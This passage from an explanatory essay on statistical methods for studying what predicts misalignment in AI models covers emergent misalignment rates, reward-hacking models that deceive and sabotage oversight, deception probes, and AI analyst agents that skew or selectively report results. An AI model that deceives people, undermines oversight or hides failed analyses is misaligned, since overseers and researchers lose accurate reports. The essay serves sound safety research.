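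But these forks probably don't explain the result. Li and colleagues also published results for the other layers, the unfiltered questions, other distance measures and other ways of extracting the activations. Before fine-tuning, the same procedure gave an average correlation of only −0.07. With about 40 groups of questions, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.3 at any one layer, so picking the best layer is unlikely to have produced −0.73.

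Other findings depend more on the path. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on the same direction, a pattern in their activations that represents general misalignment. Li and colleagues found similar directions when the datasets all used an advice or chat format, but not when some contained code. For one model, the directions from medical advice and aesthetic preferences had an average similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rewriting the aesthetic preferences as code lowered the similarity to −0.12.

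The same choice can reverse the result of an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a model's activity to see what changes. Li and colleagues tested a model that gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction derived from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

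Probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, involve similar choices. Gupta and colleagues note that some deception probes use only the final token, while others use the whole response, where honest text may obscure a short lie. Circuit studies also vary in their metrics and patching methods.

### The dispute over emergent misalignment

The best-known figure for emergent misalignment is the 20% rate that Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. It comes from eight questions that they selected for their first plot. They also preregistered 48 other questions, fixing them in a time-stamped record before seeing the answers, and the rate on those was 5.7%. The rate across all 56 questions, weighted equally, is about 8%.

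A critic argued that these numbers do not show strong emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had not explained how they selected the eight questions. On the preregistered questions, the insecure-code model did about as badly as a "jailbroken" GPT-4o (5.2%), a version that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. An open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reached only 4 to 5% on both sets of questions. Some of the higher rates in the original paper came from questions that asked for answers as Python code, which made the test more like the training data.

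In their follow-up models, Turner, Soligo and colleagues obtained a rate of about 6% with insecure code on the open Qwen model, and higher rates with datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. These datasets, like much of the evaluation, consist of ordinary English questions answered with advice. The critic also concluded that misalignment spreads weakly from code to conversation and more strongly from one kind of advice to another, and that neither finding should be called "broad".

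The researchers behind the follow-up models replied that the disagreement was mostly about definitions. They used "domain" to mean a subject, not a format, so a model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then advises a user to start a pyramid scheme or murder a husband has crossed domains. They also cited OpenAI work in which training a model to exploit flaws in its tasks made it more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. The critic agreed that something real was spreading, but thought any concept would spread the same way, in proportion to its similarity to the training data.

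Part of the dispute depends on which claim the questions are meant to support. A single question may be enough to show that narrow fine-tuning can cause unrelated misbehaviour, if the original model never gives such answers and the fine-tuned one often does. Selecting questions weakens that comparison only slightly, but it undermines the 20% as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general. A predictor study needs estimates of that kind.

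Later experiments support parts of both positions. Soligo and colleagues report that their new datasets induce misalignment more consistently and coherently than earlier ones. Li and colleagues, however, rewrote datasets in another format without changing their content, and found that the code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. This supports the critic's view that format explains much of the difference between insecure code and bad advice.

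For comparison, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data. Of its coherent answers to the eight selected questions, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on the answers about excrement. These rates are close to GPT-4o's 5.7%, though the models and questions differ, so a rate of about 5% is weak evidence that harmful training content caused the misbehaviour.

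The widest comparison so far is EMERGE, the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Its developers fine-tuned each of eight open models separately on thirteen datasets, for 104 runs. They used 3,202 items from existing benchmarks to test eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with well-behaved answers.

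The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning on those prompts was not enough to cause it. This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, whose harmless datasets were deliberately strange. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the models' average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen may have changed so little because it has an unusual architecture that LoRA modifies less thoroughly.

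EMERGE also compared results on the original questions with the average shift in behaviour. Across the 104 runs, the rank correlation with that shift was 0.84 for the rate on the eight selected questions and 0.90 for the rate on all 56. Even the eight questions therefore capture the overall size of the effect fairly well. But insecure code scored 0.00 on them, averaged over the eight models, although it produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Ranking the datasets by each measure put 21% of the pairs in opposite orders.

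Models with identical rates on the eight questions can also behave differently. EMERGE's developers found 1,317 pairs of runs with identical rates, and in 68% of those pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The similar scores of the insecure-code and jailbroken versions of GPT-4o therefore don't show that the two models misbehave in the same way. However, EMERGE's results may also depend on its developers' choices, since each run used a single seed and one training recipe.

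The evidence supports the existence of emergent misalignment, but not a standard figure for its size. Anyone looking for predictors must choose among several defensible outcome measures, and choosing after seeing which one correlates best adds another forking path.

### AI agents as analysts

Gelman and Loken could only infer what researchers would have done differently. AI agents make this easier to study, because an experimenter can give the same data to many agents and record every analysis they try.

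Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, asked 150 agents to test six hypotheses about the same stock-market data. The agents disagreed, often because of one choice. For example, some measured the growth of trading volume in dollars and others in shares, and that choice accounted for 95% of the variance in their estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that chose the same measure it spanned at most 0.25. Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents five highly rated reports reduced it sharply, mainly because the agents imitated the reports.

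In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much an AI agent's instructions can change the result of its analysis. They ran 4,946 analyses with three datasets, four language models and five sets of instructions, and told the agents which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor accepted 67% of the analyses. Agents encouraged to search for support for a hypothesis were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to report support, depending on the dataset, than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

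Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an AI agent a belief can be enough to shift the estimate it reports. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relation to welfare attitudes.

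The longer search may explain why beliefs mattered more in this study. The opposing groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents saw more results, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. This is close to the process that Gelman and Loken describe, except that the agents actually ran the other analyses.

Reviewers had difficulty detecting the problem from the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts approved 31 of a sample of 40. Reports also omit some analysis decisions. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and reports from 204 AI and 19 human analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. It identified 317 forks, of which 17 were both common and seriously contested. About 7 to 9%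 of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the report.

Miao and colleagues propose an *m-value* to measure how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data. It is twice the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. If researchers picked analyses at random, 5% of results would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the immigration analyses by human researchers, 13.5% did. The figure depends on which agents generate the comparison set, though a second agent system gave very similar rankings.

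None of these studies looked for predictors of AI behaviour, but an agent searching a panel of models would face the same choices. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 100 analyses cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. At that price, an agent could try 100 analyses of each of twenty predictors for about $34. It might then give the researcher one predictor, one sensible test and a convincing explanation, without mentioning the other 1,999 analyses.

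A researcher who delegates the search should therefore keep the agent's full log, including the failed analyses, and publish the prompts, as Bertran and colleagues recommend. Agreement between several agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gao and Xiao found that each family of models had stable preferences for particular measures, and that in trial runs without proper isolation, agents found and copied one another's work. A more informative check is to give the agent the same panel with the misalignment rates shuffled. If the agent still returns a significant predictor and a good explanation, its success on the real panel is little evidence of a real relationship.

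## How much evidence a dozen models hold

A researcher can fix one predictor and one test in advance, avoid every problem in the last two sections, and still learn very little from a dozen models, because the sample is small and the models in it often resemble one another.

### Answers, seeds and models

Suppose the researcher in the running example samples 1,000 answers from each of the twelve models. Treating all 12,000 answers as separate units would lower the surprise score's p-value from 0.04 to below 10⁻³⁰. A useless predictor would also come out significant 78% of the time, because a correlation of about 0.09 with the twelve rates, in either direction, would be enough.

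Statisticians call this error *pseudoreplication*, which means counting observations as independent when they are not. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million packets in one run with one seed. The whole run counts as one experimental unit.

Collecting more answers from each model would measure its rate more precisely, but this would help little. With 1,000 answers per model, sampling error accounts for about 2% of the variance in the twelve rates, and unlimited answers would raise the correlation only from 0.60 to about 0.61. The rest of the variance comes from real differences between the trained models, and testing whether the surprise score explains those differences requires more models.

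A second training seed adds more than extra answers but less than a new model. It shows how much a model's result depends on the luck of one training run, and averaging over seeds reduces that luck. A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of independent units that a grouped sample is worth:

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

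Here N is the total number of runs and m is the number in each group. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in the outcome that lies between groups. Each run counts as an independent observation if ρ is 0, while all the runs in a group together count as only one if ρ is 1.

Schreiber and Goldstein published results for both seeds of eleven open models, or 22 runs. Those figures give a ρ of about 0.84, so the 22 runs hold about as much evidence as 22/1.84, or about 12, independent runs. Running a second seed of every model added about as much evidence as one extra model would have. This calculation applies to a predictor such as model size, which is identical for both seeds. When a predictor varies within groups, grouping reduces the effective number of runs by less.

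Seeds matter more when training is noisier. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models built from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the dataset runs from 12% to 70%). Repeating only the safety training takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but in a study of pretraining data, averaging over any number of safety-training seeds would not remove the variation between pretraining runs.

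### Related models

A researcher who can't train many models may download existing ones, but models with different names are often related. Developers commonly start from an existing model's weights, train on the same web text, or use *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Two related models may then misbehave at similar rates for reasons that have nothing to do with the predictor.

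Linguists call this difficulty Galton's problem. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because both descend from Latin, so they are not independent examples of how languages work. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tested an earlier finding that languages with more speakers have more speech sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation was 0.39, with a narrow interval. When Jäger analyzed differences between and within language families separately, the correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. The overall correlation mostly reflected a contrast between families, to which large families such as Austronesian had contributed many data points.

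In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used a method from population genetics to build family trees of AI models. They treated the openings of texts as genes and the models' continuations as variants of those genes. For each model, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 128 openings and compared the first four characters. Models that often continued in the same way counted as close relatives. The trees covered 111 open and 45 closed models and mostly grouped them into their known families. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models also appeared close together even though they come from different developers, probably because all three learned from versions of the same web archive.

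Closeness on the tree also helped predict test results. Yax and colleagues left out one whole family at a time and used these similarities to predict its benchmark scores from those of the other families. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. Related models therefore tend to perform alike, but a standard p-value calculation treats them as independent.

Models can produce similar outputs without common descent. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared models' weights instead of their outputs, and found that PhyloLM can place unrelated models from one laboratory too close together because they behave alike. But comparing weights misses other connections. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B are almost unrelated by Ritch's measure, although Meta made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then distilling it at length. Two Pythia models trained on nearly identical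 data also count as independent. For a panel, similar behaviour matters more than ancestry, so a researcher should worry about distillation and shared data even when the weights have nothing in common.

Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 93 models by their unusual answers. For 56 of them, the closest match was a model from the same family, compared with 43 expected by chance. For the other 37, it was a model from another family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict.

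Kish's formula gives a rough estimate of how much similarity within model families reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a panel has twelve models in four families of three, the predictor has the same value for every model in a family, and the within-family correlation ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 12/(1 + 2 × 0.5), or 6. A correlation of 0.60 between predictor and outcome has a p-value of 0.04 with twelve independent units but about 0.21 with six.

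Because all twelve models in the running example descend from one base model, ancestry can't create a false trend among them, but any finding may apply only to that base model. The datasets can still form families. If three of them were rewritten versions of the same medical advice, the three models trained on them would need the same treatment as three Llama models.

### A model with family-level effects

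The usual remedy is to let each family have its own typical level of misalignment. In symbols,

y = a + bx + u + e,

where y is a model's misalignment, x is the predictor, u is a shift shared by everyone in the family, and e is the remaining difference for that model. The researcher tests b, the effect of the predictor after allowing for the family. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual knowledge, also lets the effect of model size differ from one family to another.

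This requires several models per family and preferably many families. According to GYROval, common corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test at the 0.05 threshold produces false positives 8 to 12% of the time. Four families are far too few to estimate how much families vary. The equation also treats all members of a family as equally related, although a chat model is much closer to its base model than to a model in the same family released a year later.

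With so few families, a simpler check is to look for the same trend within each one. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) did this for model size and similarity to human brain activity. The correlation was 0.90 among five Gemma models and 0.89 among six Qwen models, so differences between families can't explain the trend. But four of the Qwen models had fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights) and the other two had 32 and 72 billion, so the Qwen trend depends heavily on the largest two.

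### Does size predict emergent misalignment?

The study by Schreiber and Goldstein shows how these problems affect a real result. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and separately on secure code, with two seeds for each, and had every resulting version complete 240 unfinished sentences three times. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The outcome was the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's, averaged over the seeds. The subtraction removes any harm from fine-tuning on code in general.

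The correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment (p = 0.012) comes from thirteen models. Twelve are open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. The other is GPT-4o, whose size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant effect with both seeds.

Thirteen models give only an imprecise estimate of a correlation. The standard method for calculating a confidence interval converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.67 and n = 13, z is 0.81 and the standard error is 0.32. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.43, which converts back to correlations of 0.19 to 0.89. Size could therefore explain between 4% and 80% of the variation, and even that range assumes the thirteen models are unrelated.

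Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge most of this. They warn that the correlation could depend on DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, that the apparent effect of size may be an effect of model family, and that the relation may be a threshold near 200 billion parameters instead of a steady trend.

### Leaving out one model or one family

A *leave-one-out* check repeats the analysis once for each model, with that model omitted. A *leave-one-family-out* check omits a whole family at a time, because a model's close relatives can preserve its influence on the result after it is removed.

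Schreiber and Goldstein published enough data on each model to run both checks. Their data give a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of size, somewhat higher than the reported 0.67, so the changes in the table matter more than the exact values.

| Models included | Number | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.75 |
| Without DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Without DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 |
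| Without both DeepSeek models | 11 | 0.61 |
| Without the four Llama models | 9 | 0.78 |
| Without the four Qwen models | 9 | 0.77 |
| Only models below 200 billion parameters | 9 | 0.34 |

The trend doesn't depend on any single model, and it remains without the two that Schreiber and Goldstein were worried about. Removing the DeepSeek family weakens the evidence more, leaving a p-value just under 0.05. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation is weak and could easily be due to chance, which fits the idea of a threshold.

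Accounting for model family weakens the result further. Across all thirteen models, a tenfold increase in size is associated with a rise of about 1.3 points in the outcome. Giving each family its own baseline reduces this to about 0.7 points (p ≈ 0.12). Larger models still tend to be worse within the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, so differences between developers don't fully explain the trend. But only ten models contribute to the within-family estimate, because the two DeepSeek models are the same size and GPT-4o is treated as a family of one.

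Researchers who look only at significance can easily misread leave-one-out results. In the running example, the correlation ranges from 0.52 to 0.67 depending on which model is omitted, and six of the twelve omissions push the p-value above 0.05. Omitting model G is one of the six, but it leaves the correlation at 0.60, so the p-value rises only because the sample is smaller. Omitting model K is more informative because it lowers the correlation itself.

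Other studies have also found that some results are more robust than others to removing models. In *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), one effect remained positive whichever model was left out, but the confidence interval for a related measure included zero without GLM-4. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) removed one of five families at a time. A similarity score for mathematics stayed between 0.63 and 0.78, while the score for science ranged from −0.12 to 0.49, so the science result depends on which families are in the panel.

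These checks reveal fragile results, but they can't confirm a predictor that the researcher chose using the whole panel. Confirming it requires testing it on models set aside beforehand, which a later section covers.

### Other evidence on size

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90 (p < 0.001, confidence interval roughly 0.67 to 0.97). All twelve became significantly more misaligned, so this trend does not depend on a few models with large effects. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond insecure code, but weaker evidence that it extends to other model families, because the second experiment used much the same models as the first.

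An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues, which Schreiber and Goldstein discuss, found instead that larger models tended to be less misaligned. Among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.63 (p = 0.07), which implies about nine models and a confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.06. Schreiber and Goldstein consider this compatible with a threshold, since small models show little emergent misalignment. A threshold would explain a correlation near zero better than a strongly negative one, but nine models can produce a strong correlation by chance, and the two studies measured misalignment differently. Model size is therefore a plausible predictor for very large models, but there is little support for it below about 200 billion parameters.

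### Does initial alignment predict it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reported a second predictor, a model's alignment score before fine-tuning. Models that scored higher lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 and a p-value of 0.002.

This result depends on the choice of outcome. Initial alignment predicted the drop after insecure training, but it did not predict the difference between the insecure and secure versions (correlation −0.15, p = 0.50). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning. A model that starts with a high score also has more room to drop. Initial alignment may therefore help predict how much a model will deteriorate, but it is little help in estimating the harm that insecure code adds.

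The p-value also appears to be based on the study's 23 combinations of model and seed, as if each were a separate model. A correlation of −0.60 has a p-value of 0.002 only with about 23 data points. With twelve data points, one per model, the p-value would be about 0.04.

### The smallest p-value a panel can give

Some panels are too small for any result to reach significance. Suppose three models are trained on one kind of data and three on another, and the first three all turn out more misaligned than the second three. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two labelled groups of three, and only one puts the three most misaligned models in the first group. A one-sided permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the opposite arrangement and gives 0.10. These are the lowest p-values the tests can give, however large the difference between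 the groups.

| Models per group | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

An ordinary t-test can give a much smaller p-value for the same six models, but only by assuming the rates follow a bell curve, and six numbers are too few to confirm that.

The same counting applies to the size threshold for emergent misalignment. Three of the twelve open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's panel had more than 200 billion parameters, and both models with a consistent effect were among those three. If size were irrelevant, this would happen by chance for 3 of the 66 possible pairs of models, a one-sided p-value of 0.045. That is the lowest p-value this comparison could have produced. The evidence would be weaker still if they chose the 200-billion cutoff after seeing the results.

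The limit is stricter when a predictor, such as the developer's country or the type of pretraining data, has only one value per model family, because the researcher can then shuffle only whole families. Four families have 24 orderings, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, even if each family contains fifty models.

### How many models one predictor needs

The researcher can calculate the necessary panel size before training anything. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold with 80% power, the approximate number of units is

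n = (2.80 / z)² + 3,

where z is the true correlation after the conversion used above for the confidence interval. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the power. A true correlation of 0.5 gives a z of 0.549, so the researcher needs (2.80/0.549)² + 3, or about 29 units.

| True correlation | Units needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
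| 0.6 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 13 |

By the same formula, a test on twelve units has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.73 or more. With twenty units, the threshold is about 0.59. Few single properties of a dataset are likely to predict misalignment that well. These numbers apply to one predictor tested once, and a project that tests several needs more units for the same power.

These figures also assume that the models are independent. If the models come in families of three, the predictor is constant within each family, and the within-family correlation ρ is 0.5, then detecting a correlation of 0.5 between predictor and outcome takes 58 models instead of 29. Training one model from each of several families is therefore usually better than training several from one family, unless the claim concerns only that family.

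## Null baselines and correction for a fixed list of predictors

A researcher who tests many predictors needs to know what the same search would find by chance if none of them worked. The researcher can calculate this from the number of tests, using a correction method, or measure it with a null baseline, which means running the analysis on something that cannot contain the effect. The best-known example used brain scans of a dead fish.

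### The dead salmon

A functional brain scan divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each voxel for a change in signal during a task. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.001, much stricter than the usual 0.05, and ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels. The analysis still found one active cluster in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column.

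A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of 0.001 lets through about 130 by chance on average. When Bennett and colleagues controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no active voxels remained, even with the permitted rate relaxed to 25%. The standard software already included these corrections, but not everyone used them. In the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, 60% to 75% of the relevant studies had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had made the correction.

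### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to methods for explaining AI models. The equivalent of a dead fish is a randomly initialised network, which has a real model's architecture but random weights, so it has learned nothing. The paper collects earlier findings that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of such networks. These methods include probes, feature attribution (which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output) and sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time).

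In the simplest demonstration, the researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model. They correlated the main patterns of variation in each layer's activations with whether a sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expected that doing so would remove these results, as it did for the salmon.

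Correction doesn't help when a result is far too strong to be chance but has nothing to do with training. In a second experiment, the researchers trained probes to recognise positive and negative reviews from the activations of the real BERT and of 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network's activations still carry information about the words in a sentence. If "terrible" always produces similar activations, a probe can learn to associate them with bad reviews.

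The p-value for this comparison is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (number of random networks + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The baseline takes little compute because the random networks need no training.

Two other experiments had more positive results. Probes for parts of speech beat the random baseline only in BERT's middle layers. To test probes for the locations of places, the researchers kept the initial word representations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised only the later processing. The initial representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to 38% by the last layer with randomised processing, but rose slightly with the trained layers. The model had therefore learned something about geography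 beyond its initial representations, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

### What each baseline tests

Different baselines test different null hypotheses, so a result can pass one and fail another.

| Baseline | Null hypothesis | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The method works equally well on an untrained network | Whether the model uses the information the method found |
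| Shuffled labels | The activations have no relation to the labels | Whether training created the relation or the input already contained it |
| Random components of equal size | Any set of this size has as much effect on behaviour | Whether some other set would work equally well |

Sentiment probes on BERT would easily pass a shuffled-label test because the activations contain information about sentiment. They failed against a random-weights baseline because an untrained network preserves much of that information.

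Even an explanation that passes all three may not be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off B, A alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and B does the same if the researcher switches off A. Each component looks like the full explanation, and no comparison with random networks would show that the other exists. A researcher who thought B was the full explanation could find out that A also matters by forcing A to 1 while the input is 0, because the output would change to 1 even though B stayed at 0.

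A baseline can also use tasks on which the effect should be absent. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) built a score for whether a model behaves as if it were reasoning step by step without being asked to. The score was high for multi-step word problems, but often also for single-step arithmetic and factual questions, partly because it reflected output length. After they adjusted for length, seven of the eight control results were no longer significantly positive, while the scores for the word problems remained clearly positive.

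In the running example, a researcher could recompute the surprise score with a randomly initialised model. Such a model gives nearly the same probability to every word, so its score would mostly reflect the lengths of the answers. If this score predicted misalignment just as well, the real predictor would probably be length. But this check doesn't show whether either correlation arose by chance, because both come from the same twelve models. To test for that, the researcher would need to correct for the number of predictors or shuffle the labels across the panel's models.

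### Three corrections applied to six p-values

A *fixed list* is a set of predictors that the researcher writes down in full before seeing any outcome. The table below shows invented p-values for a list of six predictors. Without correction, the first four are significant at 0.05. The other columns show the limit that each p-value must not exceed under three common corrections.

| Predictor | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
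|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only predictor 1 passes. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the predictors are related.

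Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Predictors 1 and 2 pass, but predictor 3 fails, so the rest fail too. Like Bonferroni, the method keeps the probability of making at least one false discovery at or below 5%. The threshold can loosen after predictor 1 passes because, if predictor 1 is real, at most five useless predictors remain. If it is useless, the researcher has already made a false discovery, and a second one doesn't raise the probability of making at least one. Holm's method never finds fewer predictors than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity.

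The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. Each p-value's limit is 0.05 times its rank, divided by six. The researcher starts at the bottom of the table and works up to the first p-value within its limit. Predictors 6, 5 and 4 fail, but predictor 3 passes (0.021 against a limit of 0.025), and every predictor above it then passes automatically. *Mining Genome-Wide Genetic Markers* describes an equivalent calculation, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank. For predictor 3 this gives 0.021 × 6/3, or 0.042, which is below 0.05.

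The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers any kind of dependence between tests. For six tests, it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, or 2.45, and none of the six predictors would pass.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes most sense when a list contains many real effects, as in genetics. A list for a small panel may contain only one real effect. In that case, the strongest predictor usually has to meet the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, which is the same as Bonferroni's. If every predictor on the list is useless, any discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of making at least one false discovery, which is the error rate Bonferroni controls.

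### Twenty predictors on twelve models

With twenty predictors, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. On a panel of twelve models, a predictor needs a correlation of about 0.78, positive or negative, to pass. The table shows how quickly the required correlation rises and how often a predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 would reach it.

| Predictors on the list | Threshold for each | Correlation needed | Power if the true correlation is 0.5 |
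|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.67 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.78 | 7% |

To have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold on a list of twenty, a predictor would need a true correlation of about 0.86. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with the same power would take about 53 models for a list of twenty, compared with 29 for a single predictor. Shortening the list is one of the easiest improvements. Cutting it from twenty predictors to three roughly triples the power for each one that remains, provided the researcher makes the cuts before seeing the outcomes.

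### Shuffling the outcomes

Bonferroni and Holm use only the number of predictors, so they treat twenty versions of one measurement like twenty unrelated ones. The shuffled-outcome test takes the overlap into account. It extends the permutation test for one predictor to the whole list:

1. Calculate the correlation of every predictor on the list with the real misalignment rates, and note the strongest, ignoring its sign.
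2. Shuffle the misalignment rates among the models, leaving all the predictors in place.
3. Recalculate every correlation and keep only the strongest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.

The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose strongest correlation is at least as strong as the real one, counting the real ordering as one of the shuffles. The surprise score's corrected p-value would be about 0.24 if the score were the best of seven unrelated predictors on a fixed list, and about 0.55 if it were the best of twenty.

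The test works because a list produces at least one false positive exactly when its strongest useless predictor passes the threshold, as the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains. If the strongest shuffled correlation exceeds the threshold only 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) therefore stays at 5%. The researcher can use the same threshold for the second- and third-best predictors.

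Each shuffle reorders the outcomes but leaves the predictors unchanged, so predictors that are similar in the real data stay similar in every shuffle. If all twenty are unrelated, the test requires a correlation of about 0.78, about the same as Bonferroni. If they are four measurements, each recorded in five nearly identical ways, the required correlation falls to about 0.7. If all twenty are nearly the same, it falls close to the 0.58 required for a single test. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that a procedure of this kind has close to the best possible power for many sets of related tests, but only as the number of tests becomes very large.

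In the forking paths example described earlier, a researcher with 32 defensible ways to calculate the misalignment rate and twenty predictors has 640 combinations to test, and a Bonferroni correction would require a correlation of about 0.90. But the 32 rates are mostly similar, so a shuffled test over all 640 combinations would be much less strict, provided the researcher keeps each model's 32 rates together when shuffling.

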